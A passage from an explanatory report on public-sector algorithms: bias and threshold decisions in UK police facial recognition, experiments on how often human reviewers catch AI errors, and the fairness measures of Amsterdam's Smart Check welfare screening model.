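| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 23.7% | 18.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 51.0% | 43.7% | 11.6% |

The best-known false positive rates, 5.5% for Black subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 0.04% for white subjects, were measured at a threshold of 0.80. The laboratory analysed that threshold because the differences there were large enough to test. The Home Office has not disclosed which threshold the police use. It says only that at the operational setting the software returned the true match in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, that rate reached 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, so the police were probably using a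 threshold in that range. At 0.75, which also fits the Home Office's description, false positives for Black subjects were more than four times as common as at 0.80.

Within these averages, rates varied widely by sex and age. At 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women but 0.4% for Black men, and 5.2% for people in their twenties but 0.1% for those aged 42 and over. These rates are imprecise because they come from a few hundred people. For Black women the plausible range is about 5% to 15%, and the rate for white people, equivalent to one false match in 2,500 searches, is too low for a test of this size to measure precisely. The exact ratio between groups is therefore unreliable, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

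At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches in any group, but it found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the gallery, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers. The stricter threshold replaced a gap in false matches with a smaller gap in missed matches. Amsterdam's welfare screening pilot also ran into this conflict between measures of fairness.

The laboratory also estimated which groups would appear as the top candidate in false matches if police searched for people in proportion to arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 9% of these wrong candidates but 1% of the arrests used in the estimate. White men made up 29% of the wrong candidates and 69% of the arrests. These figures probably overstate the risk to Black women, who made up a sixth of the test gallery and presumably a much smaller share of the real database. The laboratory concluded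 that the choice of whom to search for can affect the demographic balance of wrong candidates more than the algorithm's bias does.

None of the rates carries over directly to police work. The real database is about a hundred times larger than the test gallery, so each probe has many more chances of matching a lookalike. The test photographs were also sharp and mostly well posed, whereas a CCTV still may be blurred or taken from above, which can lower the score of a true match. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that, according to Scottish inspectors, a "sizeable portion" of custody images collected between 2019 and 2024 were also unusable for forensic face matching. The 99% is therefore closer to a best case than to a forecast of what investigators will get.

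### The threshold goes up and comes down again

The Home Office had some warning before the laboratory's work. It tested the current algorithm in 2022, a year after installing it, and found that it returned seven times as many correct matches as its predecessor. The test also showed more false positives among women than men, and differences between racial groups. In October 2023 the policing minister nevertheless encouraged chief constables to double their searches, according to a government letter published by UK Parliament.

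The current policing minister told Parliament that the Home Office received the laboratory's first findings in March 2024 (Jones (2026), in *Police*). Police chiefs learned of them in September. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold that significantly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the following month.

The public knows about the reversal because journalists saw the NPCC's documents. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained of getting fewer "investigative leads" and said a once effective tactic now produced results of limited benefit. The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. According to the documents, the stricter threshold greatly reduced bias by race, age and gender but had "a significant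 negative impact on operational effectiveness".

Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, the month of the reversal. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it that October, and the Home Office published it on 4 December. At the usual rate, forces would have run about 350,000 searches between the reversal and publication.

The NPCC's reversal removed a safeguard whose effect had been measured. The main protection left was the two human checks, which had been in place all along. The Home Office says that police reissued their training and guidance to remind operators of these checks. But nobody had measured how often operators reject a wrong face, because the laboratory tested the software without them.

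No written standard prevented it. In a further answer in March 2026, Jones said that the Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds and that one chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on the NPCC's behalf. That officer has to balance fairness between groups against the need to find true matches. The suitability threshold for this system therefore depends on the judgement of a police officer, whose profession wants the leads the system produces.

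### Whether the police lost suspects

The police had a serious reason to object, because a rapist missed by a search may attack again. A false candidate may at first take up only a few minutes of an operator's time. Before that candidate can be arrested, two reviewers must check the match and other evidence must corroborate it. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from PND face searches.

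The share of searches that returned any candidate, right or wrong, fell from 56% to 14%, but this does not show how many suspects the police missed. The share would be highest with no threshold, because every search would then return a candidate.

The laboratory's results give a rough estimate of the loss. If the NPCC moved the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 and the system performed on real images as it did on the test images, the stricter setting would keep about 93% of the true matches that the looser one returned. After the change, 14 of every 100 searches still produced a candidate, so at most 14 produced the right person, and the looser setting would have found at most 15. On these assumptions, the police would have lost one true match per 100 searches, and the other 41 searches that now came back empty would have returned only wrong people.

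Real images are worse, so the loss could have been much larger. If the stricter setting kept only a third of true matches on CCTV stills, the 14 remaining results could have come from 42 correct ones, and the police would have lost the right person in 28 of every 100 searches. The published percentages are consistent with either a small loss or a large one. If the loss was small, reverting was a poor decision, because it brought back dozens of false leads for each suspect found. If it was large, the stricter threshold had made the tool close to useless, and the forces were right to complain.

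The police could have found out which case was closer to the truth. They had run more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024. They could have taken a few hundred in which other evidence later confirmed the suspect's identity and counted how many of those suspects scored above the stricter threshold. Wilding and Boffey's account mentions no such count, or any trial of an intermediate threshold. In the laboratory, a threshold of 0.85 kept 97.4% of true matches, reduced false positives to 0.2%, and left a gap between groups too small to be statistically significant.

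The NPCC could also have set different thresholds for different crimes. The laboratory notes that the right length for a candidate list depends on the case, and that the threshold may need to be adjusted for each use. A long list of doubtful candidates could be worth an operator's time in a murder inquiry but not in a shoplifting case. Varying the threshold would have exposed far fewer people to the bias, though the bias would have remained in murder searches.

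The police also argue that candidates are only leads. That reduces the harm of a false positive, but also the harm of a missed candidate, because an investigator who loses one lead often has others. A false lead can do harm even without an arrest. Nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a wrong match. When an MP asked for an estimate of misidentifications, Jones did not give one in his January 2026 answer. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights, and that wrong matches also divert police resources.

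### Who was not told

The decision to revert received little outside scrutiny, partly because the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) did not know about the bias. The ICO enforces data protection law, which covers police use of facial images. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the office had learned of the bias only the week before. She called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. In *Biometrics* (2025), Home Office minister Hanson confirmed that the department had briefed the ICO "ahead of its publication", but did not explain why it had waited.

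Police and crime commissioners, who hold forces to account locally, objected more strongly. Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, wrote that the police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place". They accepted that no evidence showed harm in any individual case, but thought this was "more by luck than design". They also complained that officials had known about the failures for some time without telling the affected communities or the main bodies in the sector.

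The Home Office did not brief the ICO in confidence about the early results, even after the NPCC had thought the draft reliable enough to change a national setting. The department could say that publishing a draft may mislead people if the numbers later change, but that might justify only some delay in publication, and doesn't explain why it didn't tell the regulator. If the ICO had known in October 2024, it could have asked for the number of lost true matches before forces went back to the old threshold. By the time it found out, the old threshold had been back in use for over a year.

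The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (4 November 2026) has since announced an independent watchdog for police use of current and future technologies. To prevent a repeat, the watchdog would need a right to see test results when officials receive them.

### What inspectors and auditors found in 2026

When the Home Office published the test results, it asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use retrospective searches and whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectorate reported in November 2026. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, summarises the findings, which cast doubt on the human checks. Officers sometimes relied too heavily on a possible match without doing enough other checks. Forces did not always log their searches, and they kept custody images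 they should have deleted.

The missing records also weaken the police's statement that they knew of no wrongful arrests. If nobody records that a face match first drew attention to a suspect, neither the suspect nor a later reviewer can trace a wrongful arrest back to the software. The images that forces should have deleted put more people at risk, because each one shows someone who should no longer appear in any search.

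UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. That is higher than both the 14% that the NPCC recorded under the stricter threshold and the 56% before it. The inspectorate may have counted searches of other databases too, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the police have not returned to the stricter threshold.

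The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, published in March 2026, reported that audits of the Essex and Leicestershire forces had found both good practice and weaknesses. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*, the ICO found a high level of assurance for Essex's retrospective searches but only a reasonable level for its live cameras.

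Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that, across the five forces the ICO had audited by August, compliance was better for live cameras than for retrospective searches. The ICO called for improvements in senior oversight, training, record keeping and image retention. It also told forces to check that their systems are accurate and to reduce the risk of bias. A force can do only part of this alone for the PND, because the Home Office buys the algorithm and one chief constable sets the threshold for all forces.

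### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office's longer-term answer is a new national face-matching service with an algorithm from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm on the same set of volunteers. *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, from Biometric Update, reports that it returned 100% of true matches and no false positives in any group across a range of thresholds. On these images, the police would not have to choose between finding suspects and treating groups equally. Idemia scores faces on a different scale, so its thresholds can't be compared with Cognitec's.

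This is much better than Cognitec's result, but it doesn't rule out errors. The volunteers included 60 Black women. By the calculation used earlier for clean pilots, finding no false matches among 60 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Three-quarters of the volunteers were 42 or younger, so the test gives little information about the elderly. That matters because differences in error rates between demographic groups are common in the industry. CaraComp cites research in which the best-performing system of March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. The Idemia test also used the same clear photographs and small gallery as the Cognitec test. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia results says that the department will monitor the service in use, and that the police can change the settings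 as a matter of operational policy. Forces could therefore lower the threshold again if they again complain of too few leads.

A quicker fix may have been available. The PND was running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was current. Cognitec told Biometric Update that upgrades since 5.5 had improved accuracy and "significantly minimized bias" (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). Cognitec has an interest in making that claim, but the Home Office could have had the laboratory test version 5.9 on the same photographs.

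In December 2025 the Home Office expected operational tests of the Idemia system in early 2026. On 25 March 2026, almost a year and a half after the NPCC went back to the old threshold, Jones said the tests would take place "in the coming months" and that an evaluation would inform decisions about rollout. She gave no date for general use, and there appears to be no public confirmation since then that police have switched to the new algorithm.

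## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

After the police returned to their old threshold, the main protection against a wrong match was a person comparing two faces. The Home Office likewise relies on caseworkers to notice faulty asylum summaries. Neither has published what share of errors its reviewers catch, but researchers have measured this in experiments, usually by planting errors in a system's output and counting how many the reviewers corrected. In two of these experiments, professionals corrected between about 19% and 46% of the planted errors.

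### Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into commission errors, where professionals follow wrong advice, and omission errors, where they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. People also ignore correct advice, a tendency often called algorithm aversion. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) write in *Bias in the Loop* that people grow more averse to an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it outperforms humans overall.

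Algorithm aversion complicates the arithmetic of the invented benefits office. The earlier formula counts the errors that reviewers miss, but not the ones they add by changing outputs that were right:

**errors after review = cases × [error rate × (1 − catch rate) + (1 − error rate) × wrong-change rate]**

The wrong-change rate is the share of correct outputs that reviewers change to incorrect ones. The office's AI system got 9,100 of its 10,000 claims right. If reviewers caught 60% of the errors but wrongly changed 1% of the correct decisions, they would leave 360 errors and add 91. The total of 451 is more than the 400 under the existing process. Even with a wrong-change rate of 0.5%, the total would be about 406, still more than under the existing process.

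### Benefits caseworkers with a faulty chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the work of a benefits office. In mid-2025 the researchers gave a 45-question test on the rules of SNAP, the US food programme, to 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who advise applicants but do not decide claims. Thirty-one answered unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy for each person from 53% to 100%.

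On the 35 questions for which at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, unaided caseworkers answered 38% correctly. Those who saw a wrong suggestion answered only 18.5% correctly, a catch rate of 18.5%. The unaided figure is a rough ceiling on the catch rate, because caseworkers who do not know the answer are unlikely to correct the chatbot from memory. Wrong suggestions therefore reduced accuracy by about half. On easy questions, which at least three-quarters of the unaided group answered correctly, accuracy fell by about two-thirds.

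The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its true accuracy (0.04), and they reported following it about 70% of the time regardless of its quality. Years of experience made little difference.

Even so, caseworkers' average accuracy rose from 49% without the chatbot to 70% with it. The worst chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, still raised it to 57%. Caseworkers also ignored some correct suggestions. When shown one on the same 35 questions, they still answered wrongly 27% of the time.

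An official could cite these results to support approving the chatbot, but not relying on human review as the safeguard. Caseworkers might catch a larger share of errors in a real office because they can consult a policy manual, whereas the researchers asked participants not to use search engines or other tools. But 37% of participants failed a check on whether they were reading carefully, and caseworkers in a busy office may be no more careful.

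### Doctors, training and warnings

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a radiology experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience helped more. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
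|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column shows the catch rate. The hypothetical office needed a catch rate of about 56% to match its existing process, and even the most experienced radiologists fell short of that.

Training reviewers in the weaknesses of AI does not seem to stop its errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic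 reasoning, against 84.9% for those with error-free advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped somewhat.

A warning about the particular case did help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial with 72 trained doctors. Half of them saw ChatGPT's recommendations alone. The other half also saw its general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, coloured according to the average rating from three other language models. The second group scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The benefit depends on the other models not making the same errors as ChatGPT, and nobody can be sure of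 that when the cause of an error pattern is unknown.

Some studies report far lower rates of automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that doctors adopted a harmful error in 0.2% of AI-assisted readings. Both figures are shares of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right, so a system that is seldom wrong will produce a low rate even if reviewers miss every error.

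Critics also question the choice of participants in this research. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weak or absent in studies where experts did a task from their own job, and suggests that paid online participants have little reason to check carefully. However, the radiologists were experts doing something close to their normal work, and most caught no more than a quarter of the errors.

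### Recruiters and bankers with a discriminatory system

Noticing that a system disadvantages a group is harder than noticing one wrong answer, because each decision may look reasonable alone. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct such a pattern. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed.

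Some professionals decided alone, while others saw recommendations from one of two systems. The "fair" system ignored gender and nationality. The "generic" system used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also explained how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

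Despite the warning and the explanations, the professionals followed the generic, discriminatory system as often as the fair one. They had favoured women without AI, but with the generic system they discriminated against women and Italian applicants. The fair system removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias.

The professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But their reasons for overriding it were unrelated to its bias, so much of the bias remained in their final decisions. A department that counts how often its staff disagree with a system therefore learns little about whether they are correcting an error pattern. To find that out, it has to compare the final decisions across groups.

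The experiment may have made the result worse, because the generic system predicted performance more accurately than the fair one and so gave the professionals a financial reason to follow it. But real employers can create the same pressure, and participants said in follow-up interviews that they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness.

### Social workers who used a score well

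People did much better in the trial reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), which covered 4,681 children reported to the child protection service of an American county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which families to investigate, and could investigate only about 30% of them. For a random selection of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The teams looked up the score in at least 73% of these decisions and were free to ignore it.

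Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams used the score but did not automatically follow it, and they achieved this reduction without investigating more families overall or investigating high-scoring children more often than before.

The children with the top score of 20 whom the teams chose not to investigate are a good test of the teams' judgement. When teams could not see the score, these children later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average on an index built from hospital records, compared with about 0.1 when teams could see it. The sample was small and the difference only marginally significant, but it suggests that the social workers had good reasons for most of their overrides. Grimon and Mills also simulated automatic investigation of the highest-scoring children. This would have sent investigators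 to more Hispanic and low-income families, without a greater reduction in harm to those children.

Several features of the trial probably helped. The social workers knew what the caller had just reported, which was not available to the algorithm. The algorithm gave them a prediction instead of a recommended decision, and they met as a group to discuss each family. Their notes suggest that the score drew their attention to who had custody and what had recently changed at home. Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases.

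The trial shows that professionals can make up for what a sound tool leaves out. It does not measure how often they catch errors, because nobody planted any and the score predicted harm well. Professionals would find it harder to make up for an unexplained fault in the tool.

### Omissions and rare errors

Most experiments measure only whether people follow wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public, acknowledges this limitation of its design. Reviewers probably do worse when the system leaves something out because, as with the asylum summaries, they can notice a missing fact only if they know it should be there. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, describes the same problem.

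Tools that flag cases also miss some. If a fraud screen fails to flag a claim, the claim normally never reaches a reviewer, so even careful staff can't catch the error.

Rare errors are also hard to catch because most warning signs turn out to be false alarms. Suppose an odd date appears in 80% of a system's wrong outputs and 10% of its right ones. If 30% of outputs are wrong, about three-quarters of those with an odd date are wrong, and checking them is worthwhile. If only 1% are wrong, an odd date is a false alarm about 12 times out of 13. Reviewers learn that checking suspicious outputs usually wastes their time. Psychologists find a similar effect in visual search tasks such as baggage screening, where people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

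The radiologists were shown errors in 30% of the suggestions after the first ten, and the doctors in Pakistan were shown errors in half of their cases. Reviewers of a real system with a 2% error rate may catch a smaller share of its errors. The evidence from the caseworkers is mixed. They did not follow the more accurate chatbots more often, but they were more likely to agree with a chatbot the more they had already agreed with it. Their test lasted only 45 questions, while an official may review thousands of outputs.

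### Green's argument

Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, made the best-known case against relying on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies also do harm by legitimising flawed tools. An agency that would otherwise have to repair or reject a tool can adopt it and promise that a person will check the output. If the check fails, the front-line official is blamed instead of the managers who chose the tool or the company that supplied it. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit the plan to democratic review.

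One reply is that human oversight sometimes works, so governments should test it before giving up on it. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, which covers EU politics, accepts that people often supervise AI poorly. But it cites child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's bad advice, and it calls for the EU's AI Act to require tests of human oversight. Green's own remedy is similar, since he objects to oversight that nobody has tested.

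Another reply is that weak review is better than none. If the invented office's reviewers caught only 18.5% of errors, as the Los Angeles caseworkers did, they would still prevent about 167 of the 900 wrong decisions. Whether this answers Green depends on what the office would have done without reviewers. If it would have used the AI system anyway, the reviewers help about 167 people. But if it approved the system only because review was promised, that promise raised the number of wrong decisions from 400 to about 733.

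Supporters of a tool can also argue that, like the chatbot in Los Angeles, it improves decisions even if reviewers catch few of its errors. This is a sound argument for approval when test results support it, but it depends on the combined accuracy of the tool and its users. An official who approves a tool on that basis should say so and not present the review as protection against the remaining errors.

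### What checking costs

A thorough check often means redoing the original work, which can cancel the time saved, as it probably would have in the asylum pilot. Hospitals have had the same problem with AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In real-world pilots, clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts and did not consistently save time, though many felt less burdened. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves. At a New York health system, the software drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered, and staff used only 19.4% of the drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider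 Communication* (2025). The Los Angeles caseworkers took about as long per question with the chatbot (37 seconds) as without it (38 seconds).

People check less when checking takes effort. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 online participants to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to correct each figure they marked as wrong accepted more errors. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured automation, which suggests that managers should avoid staffing a review team only with enthusiasts.

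An organisation can save money by sending reviewers only the outputs in which the system has low confidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this approach on 122 low-confidence questions, 76 of which the AI had answered wrongly. Showing people the AI's top two answers helped them when the AI was right but made no meaningful difference when it was wrong. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its answers adopted a wrong one more than half the time.

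Budget cuts can remove the reviewers. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference on 21 October 2026 that government could no longer afford to keep a human in the loop. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said. Rojas wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges and the department to monitor its networks continuously. A Customs and Border Protection adviser at the same event favoured keeping people in the loop.

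Rojas was talking about AI agents and network security, not decisions on people's benefits, although his department also runs SNAP. His alternative fits network security better because monitoring software can detect an agent opening a file it has no permission to read, whereas a wrongly refused benefit claim looks the same in a log as a correctly refused one. If an official approves a benefits tool on condition that staff review it, the organisation must fund those staff for as long as it uses the tool.

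### When review works

Reviewers add most when they have information that the system lacks. A 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, discussed in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), found that when people were better at the task than the AI, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Clinicians who check notes written by speech recognition software probably have information the software lacks, since they can usually remember the appointment. *For the record* reports that review cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, which implies a catch rate of about 88%.

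This is a problem for government because agencies usually adopt a system for work it does faster or better than their staff. An agency can divide the work so that staff handle the parts they do best. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to combine the results of 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone, but about a third of a standard deviation worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the studies differed in other ways that might explain this. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the model's answers did not show the same over-reliance.

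A reviewer who has to check the whole output can reach their own decision before seeing it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when they do this. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* decided first, and crossed the decision threshold to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 assessments. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Deciding first takes as much work as doing the task without AI, so an organisation may be able to require it only for the most serious decisions or for a sample.

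Explanations are a less reliable aid. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations, but *Human-AI Complementarity* reports that explanations and confidence scores do not consistently help people judge when to trust AI, and can increase over-reliance. Both findings can be true if explanations persuade people to accept both good and bad advice. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked instead for clearer guidance on when to override the system and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out right.

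An organisation can measure its own catch rate during a pilot by planting errors in the outputs that reviewers see and removing any they miss before a decision takes effect. The planted errors should resemble the real ones, include omissions and be about as rare. If the invented office's reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 72%, so the office could not tell whether it had reached the 56% it needs. At the same measured rate of 60%, it would need about 470 planted errors to show that the true rate is above 56%. It would also have to repeat the test after launch, because reviewers may pay less attention once they are used to a system that is usually right.

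## Amsterdam's welfare screening pilot

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals often overrode a biased system but left much of its bias in place. Amsterdam instead tried to remove the bias from its tool for screening welfare applications. In 2022 the city tested the tool, found that it wrongly flagged too many people with a migration background, and corrected it. The corrected tool passed a retest, but when the city used it on real applicants in 2023, it was biased in the opposite direction, and the city ended the project.

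### How Smart Check chose applicants

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to the investigations department. The city built Smart Check to take over this first screening. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), investigators can request an applicant's bank records, summon them to city hall and in some cases visit their home unannounced. Payments may be late during an investigation. Investigations can end in a rejection, a lower benefit or a corrected form, but more than half of them find no wrongdoing.

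The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them uncovering real errors. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. Officials also had in mind a national scandal in which the Dutch government used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children.

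Much of the public information about the model comes from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports. The city gave them the model and ran their tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. Its 15 inputs included the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, though they knew that other inputs could stand in for them. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

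### Four measures of the same bias

A false positive here is an applicant the model flagged but whose application did not warrant investigation. City staff decided which applications warranted it, and the city admitted that these judgements were partly subjective. Lighthouse Reports published percentages for the original model that let us calculate how it treated 1,000 applicants in each group.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
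|---|---|---|
| Flagged, investigation warranted | 209 | 354 |
| Flagged, not warranted (false positives) | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, investigation warranted | 261 | 243 |
| Not flagged, not warranted | 393 | 226 |

These counts give four measures of fairness. By each measure, the model is fair if the two groups have the same percentage.

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
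| Statistical parity | Everyone flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | False positives ÷ all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | False positives ÷ applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | False positives ÷ everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was 29% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one when measured by false positive share, and 70% more likely by false positive rate, which counts only people who did not need investigating. But Dutch applicants fared worse on false discovery rate, meaning that a larger share of the flags against them were wrong.

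Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It argued that the false discovery rate reflects the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

The four measures conflict because the groups differ in their true rate, the share of applications that warrant investigation. In these data it was 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. The measures are linked:

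**false positive share = share flagged × false discovery rate = false positive rate × (1 − true rate)**

If a developer equalises the share flagged and the false discovery rate across both groups, the share of each group wrongly flagged is also equal. But if the groups' true rates of error differ, their false positive rates must differ too, unless the model makes no false positives. If the developer instead equalises the false positive rate and the false discovery rate, the model has to flag the group with more errors less often, which defeats its purpose.

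The city's own target had a similar drawback. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged about 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating, but only 26% of such Dutch applicants. This particular conflict shrinks when few applications contain errors. If the true error rates were 6% and 8%, wrongly flagging the same share of all applicants in each group would make the risk of being wrongly flagged differ by only about 2% between applicants who did not need investigating in the two groups.

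When the city closed the gap in false positives, the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports argues that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. That is too strong, since a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, but the city did not have one.

### The first test and the correction

The data scientists trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They then ran it on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results came in May 2022. By the city's chosen measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than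 women.

The city then measured the bias of its existing process, which few organisations do. It found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the reverse of the model's pattern.

To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula. Each case's weight is the number of cases with the same group and outcome expected if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual number in the data.

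In an invented example, two groups have 500 past cases each. Investigation was warranted in 300 cases in the first group and 200 in the second. If group made no difference, each would have 250 warranted cases. Warranted cases therefore get a weight of 250/300, or 0.83, in the first group and 250/200, or 1.25, in the second. Unwarranted cases get 1.25 in the first group and 0.83 in the second. After weighting, investigation appears warranted in 50% of cases in both groups, so the model is less likely to rely on inputs that stand in for group membership. Amsterdam reweighted cases this way for Western and non-Western nationalities.

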